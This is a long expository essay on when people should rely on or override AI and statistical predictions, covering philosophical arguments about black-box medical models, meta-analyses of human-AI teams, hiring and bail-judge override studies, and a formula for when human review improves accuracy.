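The clearest case of explanations helping people overcome an AI's errors comes from the book reviews in Bansal's study. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation of its answer did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could classify these reviews correctly on their own, so they could see that the AI had made a mistake. The researchers suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after a few obvious mistakes. However, the result rests on only the 8 reviews,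 out of 50, that the AI got wrong.

Explanations can also help people check a model's math, since following a proof is usually easier than finding one. The solution has to be legible, as in OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment.

A doctor cannot check a predicted complication this way, but she can check the facts behind the prediction. If a score includes three points for kidney disease but the patient's kidneys are healthy, anyone who compares the score with the patient's file can find the error and subtract the points.

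## Can it be rational to rely on an accurate system that nobody can explain?

A doctor who cannot check a model's prediction of a complication still has to decide whether to believe it. The model's good record gives her a reason to believe it, even if nobody can explain why the model predicted a complication for this patient. Philosophers treat this as a question about justified belief, and they disagree about whether a good record is enough.

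### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that it can be enough, at least in medicine. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors reasonably use treatments that nobody can fully explain.
2. Their justification is that tests have shown the treatments to work.
3. Choosing a less accurate model harms patients, through missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.
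4. So where people understand causes poorly, they should not put explanation ahead of proven accuracy.

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium as a mood stabilizer for half a century without knowing why it works. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives another example, paracetamol, which people trust because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them.

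London also points out that treatments with convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, which many expected to protect them. They developed cancer and died more often than the control group.

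The conclusion does not extend to every field. Structural engineers understand loads and materials well enough to explain why a bridge will stand, so it is reasonable to expect them to do so. London also sets conditions for medical models. Developers should test a model on data from several settings, compare it with current care in trials, restrict it to the tasks they have tested, and keep checking it afterward. He would handle the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model by limiting the model to predictions that tests had validated.

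### Justification by a reliable process

Process reliabilism, a theory associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, explains why a good track record might justify belief. As Ferrario and colleagues summarize it, a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs in the relevant circumstances. Someone who sees a cup on a table is justified in believing it is there because eyesight is reliable, even if she knows nothing about optics.

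Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this theory to medical AI. In their example, a black-box program calculates chemotherapy doses, and staff are justified in trusting a dose if the program is reliable. Evidence of reliability includes comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, checks that results do not depend on a poor simplification, the program's history of success and failure, and expert judgment.

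They also argue that post-hoc explanations raise the same problem again. A heatmap comes from a second program, and the doctor needs a reason to believe that this program describes the first one correctly. If she trusts the second program because tests have shown it to be reliable, she could have accepted the same kind of evidence for the first. This argument does not apply to a points score, which needs no second program to explain it.

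A high test score is not enough to make a system reliable in this sense. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.954, which Durán takes to mean that it classified about 95% of faces correctly, although AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that overfitting did not explain the original result. Durán still denies that the network could justify believing that a person is a criminal. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, explains that, on this view, reliability depends partly on expert knowledge, and experts have no reason to think that facial structure indicates criminality.

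This answer weakens the case for ignoring how a model works. Doctors had no theory of how lithium worked either, so the lack of a theory cannot be the whole objection to the face classifier. And if experts may reject a model because its inputs make no sense, they need to know what those inputs are.

Reliability also depends on which outputs one counts. Suppose the network classifies 95% of criminals and 95% of non-criminals correctly, and 1% of a city's residents are criminals. Among 10,000 residents, it flags 95 of the 100 criminals and 495 of the 9,900 others. It classifies 95% of all residents correctly, but only 16% of those it flags are criminals. Classifying faces is therefore a reliable process, but labeling someone a criminal is not. Philosophers call the difficulty of deciding which process to assess the generality problem. A doctor faces it whenever she asks whether a model's overall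 accuracy applies to a particular patient.

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should be made with interpretable models, and that these need not be less accurate. Where that is true, London's third premise does not apply, because the interpretable model makes no more errors than the opaque one. Her other arguments concern faults that may not show up in an accuracy figure.

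She doubts that a post-hoc explanation will reveal such faults. In one of her examples, an image classifier produces nearly the same heatmap for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" when given a photograph of a dog. The heatmap shows which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them.

One such fault involved a neural network that read chest X-rays. Researchers noticed that it was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's condition. A network like this could test well at one hospital and fail at another with different equipment.

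Mistakes in the data are another concern. The re-arrest model COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one mistake is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

The chance is about 3% for a form with three entries. Rudin presents a short list of rules that uses only age, sex and the number of past offenses. On data from a Florida county, it predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

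This objection is mainly to long forms and secrecy. COMPAS is not a neural network, and Rudin thinks people could probably read it if its owner published it. A realistic accuracy test would include typing mistakes, so it could measure their average effect, but it couldn't identify which defendant's record contains a mistake. If that defendant's lawyer could see the entries and how much each one counted, she could find the mistake and show that it mattered.

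London and Rudin disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rudin considers a rule that would forbid black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. London's argument gives no reason to oppose this rule, since it would not reduce accuracy for patients. They disagree only when the black-box model is more accurate, and Rudin wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed one. Such cases are more likely now that tabular foundation models have become more accurate than additive models.

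### A drug trial and a test at one hospital

London's comparison with drugs depends on how well the model has been tested. Suppose a hospital tries a model on 1,000 of its past patients and finds that it is correct for 970 of them. The margin of error is about one percentage point either way, but that accounts only for chance in sampling similar patients. The test does not show how accurate the model would be in another hospital, or in the same hospital five years later.

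*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that learns that patients from one zip code, where a factory pollutes the area, tend to have more serious cancer. When a scan is unclear, the model correctly leans toward a serious diagnosis for these patients. Then the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model continues to make the same diagnosis. Surgeons may then remove tumors that would never have caused harm. Nobody can easily tell from an individual patient that the operation was unnecessary, so Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomized trials would reveal the problem.

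A drug trial assigns patients to treatment at random and measures whether the treated patients do better. A test on past records shows whether an algorithm's predictions were correct, but not whether patients benefit when doctors act on them. Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data.

Durán and Jongsma accept that a system's reliability can vary from place to place, as it did for Watson for Oncology, a program that recommends cancer treatments, between a cancer center in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. Drugs have a similar problem, since the patients a doctor sees often differ from those in the trials. But unlike aspirin, a model may also depend on a hospital's X-ray machines or record-keeping. The comparison with drugs therefore supports relying on a model that has passed the tests London asks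 for, but gives much less support for relying on one that a single hospital has checked against its own records.

An explanation can help where nobody has tested the system yet. If doctors could see that the cancer model used the zip code, they would know to distrust it as soon as the factory closed. A reliabilist can accept this, because the explanation provides evidence about when the process is reliable. Durán and Jongsma themselves include transparency among their signs of reliability, and at one point they call it necessary. Véliz and colleagues note that this is hard to reconcile with Durán and Jongsma's claim that a system can be trustworthy without it.

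### A better record or a better reason

Now suppose the tests are good. On the same yes-or-no question and the same kind of patient, a model is right 97% of the time, and a doctor, who can give reasons, is right 90% of the time. Over 1,000 patients, the model makes 30 errors and the doctor makes 100.

When the doctor and the model disagree, exactly one of them is right. The model makes only 30 errors, so the doctor can be right in at most 30 disagreements. The model is right for 70 more patients than the doctor, so it must also be right in 70 more of the disagreements. In the doctor's best case, she is right in 30 disagreements and the model is right in 100, so when they disagree, the model is right about 77% of the time or more. A patient who knows nothing else should believe the model, even if the doctor sounds persuasive.

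More information could change this. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 patients have a rare blood disorder. If the model is right about 962 of the other 980, it could be right about only 8 of these 20 and still be right 97% of the time overall. If the doctor is right about 18 of the 20, a patient with the disorder should believe her. A separate test on patients with the disorder would reveal this difference without an explanation of the model. The doctor's reasons matter more if they include information the model did not have, such as that the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, because her average accuracy of 90% is then a poor guide to whether she is right about this patient.

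Believing a prediction also doesn't settle how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma describe a model that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Two doctors accept the prediction and put safety first, but one gives antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

### Whether human reasons are faithful

A doctor's stated reasons may also be post-hoc explanations, as Lipton observed of people in general. London adds that clinical judgment often relies on associations in the doctor's brain that nobody can inspect. He argues for this but does not measure how often doctors' stated reasons are wrong. If he is right, rejecting a model because nobody can trace its reasoning holds it to a standard that doctors don't meet either.

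Babic and colleagues distinguish between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favor of the act. An American appeals court looks for legal errors and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. It does not normally try to discover what motivated the judge. Babic and colleagues think that post-hoc explanations are presented as motivating reasons but are normative ones at most. LIME, for example, fits a simple formula to a black-box model's behavior near one case. Two people refused loans by the same model could receive different formulas, and neither formula would be the one the model used.

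Rudin's demand for faithful explanations is strongest when people are looking for a model's faults, and weaker when they only need to decide whether one decision is sound. If a doctor recommends surgery and cites a scan showing a blocked artery, a colleague can judge from the scan whether surgery is appropriate, even if the doctor first decided on a hunch. But suppose she tends to dismiss pain in elderly patients and always cites their blood tests. Her colleagues could find each decision defensible and miss the pattern. To predict her next mistake, they would need to know what really influences her, and the same is true of a model.

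### What the person affected is owed

A person may have a claim to reasons even when a decision is correct. *The Right to Explanation* discusses IMPACT, a system that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers. The city used its results to help decide whom to fire, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a math teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

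The paper bases a right to explanation on what it calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules that govern them, plan their lives around those rules, and challenge mistakes. This matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot reasonably avoid them. Even if a system were right about 97% of teachers, the other 3% would need to know what had gone wrong to appeal.

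Buijsman compares the opposing view to John Rawls's account of imperfect procedural justice, which holds that a procedure is just if it produces the right result often enough. A criminal trial is the standard example. But trials get good results partly because defendants can hear the evidence, answer it and appeal, and this would be difficult if courts gave no reasons.

A fired teacher needs to know the rule the city applied and the facts it relied on, but not every weight in a neural network. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) observes that officials can explain a decision without analyzing their private motives, by giving its rationale and showing that someone with the proper authority made it and treated like cases alike. The paper argues that officials owe such explanations to the political community, and can sometimes give them to its representatives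 instead of to each person affected.

Cordasco and Véliz argue that self-advocacy cannot support a general right to detailed explanations. To be useful, an explanation must be accurate and open to an independent check. But in some decisions, people discover the right criteria only as they go, as when a company hires for a role that has never existed. Requiring detailed explanations would make such decisions worse, whether people or AI systems make them. They think that legality, fairness or trust can still justify an explanation in particular cases. Their argument seems weaker against the teachers' claim, since a city that fires people under a fixed scoring system has already chosen its criteria.

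Patients may also need reasons in order to make their own choices. Véliz and colleagues imagine a black-box model that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may assume that a longer life is worth more pain, and a patient who disagrees might never learn of the assumption. Durán and Jongsma think the fault in such cases is the lack of choice, not the opacity. They would have the system list several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, so that doctor and patient can discuss them.

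### Whether better technique can remove the conflict

In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz ask whether choosing between accuracy and interpretability requires a moral judgment. They say that a genuine trade-off exists only if nobody can achieve both aims together and the choice is hard, with each option better in some important way. If either condition fails, the choice can be settled without moral values.

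Better technique can sometimes make a model both accurate and explainable. On suitable tabular data, a readable model may be as accurate as a black box. For breast scans, researchers built a neural network that compares parts of an image with typical examples it has learned, and it was nearly as accurate as the best models. Grote and Buchholz admit that calling this network interpretable changes the meaning of the word, because the network is not simple.

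In other cases, accuracy clearly matters more than explainability. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and scientists can treat its predictions as hypotheses and test them by experiment. They want the most accurate predictions available, so they have little reason to prefer a less accurate model that they can understand.

Hospital decisions are rarely this easy, because a doctor often has to act before any test can confirm the prediction, and the patient may want reasons. If an additive model makes 14 more errors per 1,000 patients than a black box, better technique might close the gap. The model's readability might also make up for those errors if it helped staff find faults that caused more than 14 errors per 1,000 patients. Both possibilities can be measured. But if a gap remains, the hospital has to make an ethical choice about how many extra errors to accept so that it can give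 patients reasons.

Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. They also leave out foundation models, because it is often unclear how to measure the accuracy of a model trained on much of the internet.

Buijsman raises a different objection to London's argument. In high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so the decision's accuracy can differ from the model's. Patients may therefore be no better off even when it is reasonable to believe the model's output.

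## How often does adding a human lower performance?

If a person makes the final decision, an accurate model helps only to the extent that they keep its correct outputs and change its wrong ones. Researchers began studying this long before anyone used neural networks, by comparing experts with simple formulas.

### Formulas against experts

In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which Illinois prisoners would violate parole. He scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as age, type of offense and whether he had ever held a job, and added up the points. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) compares the results with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists predicted that a man would keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the score. When they predicted a violation,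 they were right 30% and 51% of the time, compared with 51% for the score. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the score gave a prediction for every man.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered this study and a dozen others in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He considered only questions with a few possible answers and assumed that the expert and the formula had the same information. The formulas were seldom worse than the experts and often much better. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons. The formula or other fixed rule did better by about five percentage points or more in 63 of them, and the expert did better by that much in only 8. The two were roughly equal in the other 65. In a second review, from 2006, 52% of 48 comparisons favored the statistical method and 10% favored the expert.

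Recht argues that Meehl's rules made this outcome almost inevitable. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 70 of them will recover. A formula that predicts recovery for everyone is right 70 times. A doctor who works from the same records cannot tell the patients apart, so she cannot expect to do better. If she feels that some must do badly and picks 30 at random, she can expect to be right about 49 of the 70 she predicts will recover and 9 of the other 30, or 58 in all. The argument requires that there be enough past cases to show what usually happens, that the future resemble the past, and that everyone accept the average as the standard of success.

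Experts are most likely to beat a formula when they have information that the formula lacks. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays. A formula predicts that he will go this Friday, but a person who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict that he won't, and will almost certainly be right. Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such things, but he insisted on counting how often they were right when they acted on them.

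The count matters because people may think they see an exception like the broken leg when there is none. Suppose the formula predicts that the professor will go to a movie on each of 1,000 Fridays and is right on 900. An observer overrides it on the 10 Fridays when he really can't walk, and gains 10 correct predictions. She also overrides it on 50 Fridays when he merely looks tired. He goes anyway on 45 of those, so she gains 5 and loses 45. She ends with 870 correct predictions, 30 fewer than the formula alone, even though knowing about the broken leg helped her.

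### Adding a person to the AI

For their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments that had measured the performance of a human alone, an AI alone and a human assisted by the AI. Meehl had compared only a human alone with a formula alone. Of 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, 74 qualified. They described 106 experiments and yielded 370 results.

Some of the experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*:

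*g* = *J* × (average score of assisted humans − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants. *J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means that assisted humans scored about 2.3 points below the baseline, or 4.6 points if the standard deviation is 20. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

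| Assisted humans compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of human alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human alone was better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

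On average, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination commonly outperformed the person alone (augmentation), but it was uncommon for it to outperform both (complementarity).

The result depended most on whether the human or the AI was better alone. Part of the contrast between the third and fourth rows of the table comes from a change in baseline. Where the human was better, the baseline is the human alone, so 0.46 is the gain from the AI's advice. Where the AI was better, people gained even more from its advice (0.74 over working alone) but still performed well below the AI alone. A hospital that buys a more accurate model may therefore see its doctors improve, yet letting them decide may lower performance more, compared with using the model alone.

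The experiments on hotel reviews and birds, described earlier, fit this pattern. The people judging hotel reviews were less accurate than the AI and would have gained another four points by always accepting its answer. The people classifying birds were more accurate than the AI and reached 90% with its help, compared with a midpoint of about 77% between their own accuracy and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI, though the meta-analysis did not test this.

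In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as "fake" or "genuine". In creation tasks, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 results, so it could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Neither giving people an explanation nor telling them how confident the AI was made a significant difference to either comparison.

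### What the average leaves out

The average of −0.23 doesn't mean that adding a human usually lowers performance, because the results varied enormously. *I*², the percentage of the variation between results that chance in sampling participants cannot explain, was 97.7%. The average is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a particular hospital. Whether the hospital's doctors or its model are more accurate would be a better guide.

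The experiments may also differ from real work. Researchers mostly built their own tasks and platforms, and in more than 95% of the systems the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. There were signs that journals favor studies in which AI helps people, so publication bias may have inflated the 0.64. There were no such signs for the comparison with the better of the human alone and the AI alone.

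Another limit is that the search ended in June 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro's team looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer systems may have been easier to work with, or the smaller set of studies may have been too varied to show a clear effect.

In a report reproduced in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, an anonymous reviewer of an early draft objected that people supervise AI in high-stakes work because they fear rare, serious errors, which average performance does not capture. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 2 of them do 100 units of harm each while the other 48 do 1 unit each, for a total of 248. If a person checking the AI's work catches the two serious errors but introduces 22 ordinary ones, the number of errors rises to 70 but the harm falls to 70 units. The check is clearly worthwhile,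 even though it lowers accuracy by two percentage points.

In the published version, Vaccaro and colleagues agree that people may be worth including for this reason, and they recommend measures that weigh errors by the harm they cause. But the reviewer assumes that people catch the serious errors. If the human in the example missed both and still introduced 22 ordinary errors, the harm would rise to 270. Most experiments are too small to show whether people catch serious errors. Some in the meta-analysis used as few as 15 images and others as many as 500. At a rate of 2 serious errors per 1,000 images, even 500 images would contain only one on average.

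### Results with language models

The same team has since repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI, which includes language models and image generators. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents search for new studies, read them, extract the numbers and update the results on a schedule. By October 26, 2026, the agents had screened 15,495 records and included 420 papers with 1,955 results, almost none of them from the earlier meta-analysis.

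Assisted humans again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This loss is larger than the −0.23 from 2024, but the difference may be due to chance because the two confidence intervals overlap so much. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced the loss to −0.20. The loss appeared again in a new and mostly separate set of studies, which makes it less likely that it was peculiar to older systems.

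The estimate of the loss is based on much less evidence than the estimate of the gain. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, from 54 of the 451 experiments, included a measurement of the AI working alone. Without that measurement, the other experiments cannot show whether people improved or worsened the AI's performance. The researchers also required peer review, which takes time, so the systems in these experiments are older than the ones people use now. Because AI agents did nearly all the work, the data may also contain undetected errors. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second AI model, from a different developer, rechecked 30 more and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

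Unlike in 2024, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation. The explanations may have persuaded people to follow a more accurate AI, as in the earlier experiments that Bansal's team examined. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that they tested one factor at a time and that experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. They also found larger gains where the human and the AI handled different parts of a task.

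*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) argues that even a large comparison of averages cannot explain why a human-AI combination succeeds. It instead proposes a statistical model of the human and the AI working together, to isolate the part of the gain that neither contributes alone.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

People outside the laboratory have experience, information and something at stake, so their overrides might be better than those in laboratory studies. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call center work. The test was an online questionnaire on technical skills, personality and reasoning, and an algorithm used the answers to rate each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

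The companies cared most about how long workers stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%, so managers with the test did better than managers without it.

The researchers counted exceptions to see what the managers' own judgment added. An exception occurs each time a manager hires someone over a better-rated applicant who goes without a job. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each. That makes two exceptions, because the yellow worker was hired over two greens. Hiring both yellows would have made six, the maximum, so the manager's exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average rate across the companies was 22%.

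Among 445 managers, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) went with workers staying about 6% less time, even when the researchers compared managers at the same location with similar applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, more exceptions should have gone with longer stays. The test also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by about a quarter at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about a tenth where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

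In the companies that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that managers who made more exceptions got more productive workers in return for shorter stays.

The study was not a randomized experiment. Its data also did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants hired only after the greens had turned the job down. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Because the result is an average, it does not show what share of managers, if any, would have done better than a rule of always hiring the best-rated applicant. The researchers add that managers' judgment may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

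### Outcomes that nobody sees

The most direct way to evaluate an exception would be to compare the person the manager hired with the person the hiring test preferred. But nobody can observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed in the job. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, in which the decision being studied determines which outcomes appear in the data.

Hoffman and colleagues partly avoided this problem by studying applicants whom a manager had passed over one month and hired later. Greens hired this way stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Greens who had been passed over for a red applicant stayed 14% longer than the red, and yellows stayed 12% longer. These late hires are only a fraction of the people whom managers passed over, but they provide no evidence that the managers had seen something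 the test had missed.

The problem is worse in bail decisions, where a judge decides whether to release or jail a defendant before trial. A jailed defendant cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside, so his record looks the same whether or not the judge was right to hold him. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and judges release 88 of them, of whom 11 miss court or commit a crime. To calculate the algorithm's failure rate, we need to know how many of the other 12 would have done the same. If they resemble the 88, one or two would have, and the rate is about 12.5%. If the judges detained them for good reason, perhaps 8 would have, and the rate is 19%.

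More data of the same kind would not settle the question. Filling in the missing outcomes with those of released defendants who have similar records would not settle it either, because the judge may have acted on something that is not in the record. Human review is supposed to contribute that kind of knowledge.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated the missing outcomes in a study of 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

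The method relies on the court having assigned judges to shifts almost at random, so that each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score, and their cases show what happens when almost nobody is detained. Suppose that among low-score defendants, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 14%, which estimates the misconduct rate if the algorithm released them all. The extension was short in the real data because many judges had high release rates.

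The researchers then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a lenient judge wouldn't look bad merely for releasing more people. If a judge released 85% of defendants, the researchers compared that group with the 85% who had the lowest risk scores.

At equal release rates, the share of released defendants who missed a court date or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. Because of the selective-labels problem, best-case and worst-case assumptions about the detained defendants would, on their own, have put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%.

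The algorithm in this court was a readable one that added up points for facts such as the defendant's age and past convictions. It predicted misconduct about as well as a boosted-tree model. The judges had been trained in the scoring system, and each defendant's report listed the facts behind the score. Most judges still overrode the algorithm badly, so a readable model was not enough to produce good overrides.

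Two features of the court may have made the judges look worse than they would elsewhere. They generally decided before the hearing, using a written report. The report included some facts the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charges and signs of mental illness, but the judges had not yet heard from the defendant or the lawyers. The law also required them to consider only the risk of misconduct. If some judges pursued other aims, the comparison would count the resulting decisions as errors, although Angelova and colleagues found similar results for different groups of defendants and types of misconduct.

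The successful 10% of judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. A second model predicted the judges' decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The successful judges did better than the decisions it predicted for them, which suggests that whatever else they considered was useful. The other judges did worse than their predicted decisions. In a survey, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

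Letting only the successful judges override the algorithm would be difficult because they are hard to identify. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but they had similar years of experience. Even with hundreds of cases per judge, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show who belonged to the 10%.

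## Why can a reviewer make a better system worse?

The more accurate a system is, the more correct outputs a reviewer can spoil and the fewer errors she can fix. This is part of the reason most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode.

### The override condition

On a yes-or-no question, overriding a wrong output makes it right, and overriding a right output makes it wrong. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Then

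accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review raises accuracy only if the errors she corrects, (1 − *a*)*c*, outnumber the errors she introduces, *af*. Rearranging gives the override condition:

*c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. It is 4 for a system that is right 80% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

Suppose a doctor catches 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs, so *c*/*f* is 12. The table shows how her review changes 1,000 outputs from four systems.

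| AI alone | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 40 | 88% |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 91.5% |
| 95% | 30 | 47.5 | 93.25% |
| 99% | 6 | 49.5 | 94.65% |

The reviewer raises the accuracy of any system that is less than about 92.3% accurate and lowers the accuracy of any system above that. If the hospital replaces its 80% system with a 95% one, her review goes from removing 80 errors to adding 17.5, although her skill and habits are the same. The hospital still gains from the new system, because accuracy after review rises from 88% to 93.25%, but it would gain more by dropping the review and keeping the full 95%.

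This doctor is good at spotting errors. She is twelve times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. With the 80% system, 75% of her overrides are right, but with the 95% system only 39% are, because so few of the outputs are wrong to begin with. To improve a 99% system while still catching 60% of its errors, she would have to spoil fewer than one correct output in 165. (The formula counts all errors as equally bad, which a hospital may have good reason not to do.)

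Real reviewers often fall short by more than this. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyzed ten datasets of yes-or-no judgments people made with AI advice, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and re-arrest. On average the AI was right 77% of the time. People's own answers conflicted with correct advice in about 21% of cases and with wrong advice in about 13%. They kept their own answer in 66% of the conflicts where the advice was correct and 80% of those where it was wrong.

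If people never abandoned an answer that the AI agreed with, these averages imply that they overrode 45% of the AI's errors and 18% of its correct outputs. That is a ratio of 2.5, but when an AI is right 77% of the time, overriding it improves accuracy only if the ratio is above 3.3. People's accuracy with advice would be about 73.5%, above the 69% they would have reached alone but below the AI's 77%. In some of the datasets, however, people with advice did beat the AI.

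*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports a bigger loss. People trying to detect lies were right 76% of the time with help from a model that was right 90% of the time. By the formula, they overrode between about 16% of the model's correct judgments, if they caught none of its errors, and about 27%, if they caught all of them. Information about the model's accuracy and confidence did not prevent this.

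The hospital table assumes that *c* and *f* stay the same as the AI improves, but they might not. A doctor may learn to override a better system less often, which would lower *f*. But *c* may fall too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so very accurate output can be harder to check. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI's accuracy rises.

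The remaining errors may also be the ones the doctor cannot see. The 80% system made 200 errors, and she caught 120 of them. Suppose its developers eliminate 150 errors, including all 120 that she caught. She then catches none of the remaining 50, and her review lowers the new system's accuracy from 95% to 90.25%.

### Automation bias and automation neglect

A reviewer's values of *c* and *f* depend on how she combines the AI's output with what she already believes. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish several errors people make in doing this, including automation bias, which means giving the AI's output too much weight compared with one's own information, and automation neglect, which means giving it too little.

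Their definitions use odds. A 20% risk is the same as odds of 1 to 4, since one patient in five is ill for every four who are not. New evidence multiplies the odds by a factor: how much likelier that evidence is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so a doctor's belief after seeing the AI's output can be written as

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI's factor) + *d* × log(her own odds)

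A perfectly rational doctor has *b* = *d* = 1. Automation bias is *b* > *d*, and automation neglect is *b* < *d*.

Suppose a doctor estimates a 20% risk on her own and treats only when the risk is above 50%. The table shows her belief and decision after she sees the AI's output, if she gives her own information its proper weight (*d* = 1).

| AI's factor | Correct weight (*b* = 1) | Half weight (*b* = 0.5) | Double weight (*b* = 2) |
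|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43%, no treatment | 30%, no treatment | 69%, treatment |
| 9 | 69%, treatment | 43%, no treatment | 95%, treatment |

A doctor who gives the AI half weight when the factor is 9 withholds a treatment that the evidence supports, but she would have withheld it without the AI too. If she gives the AI double weight when the factor is 3, she starts a treatment that the evidence does not support and that she would not have given on her own.

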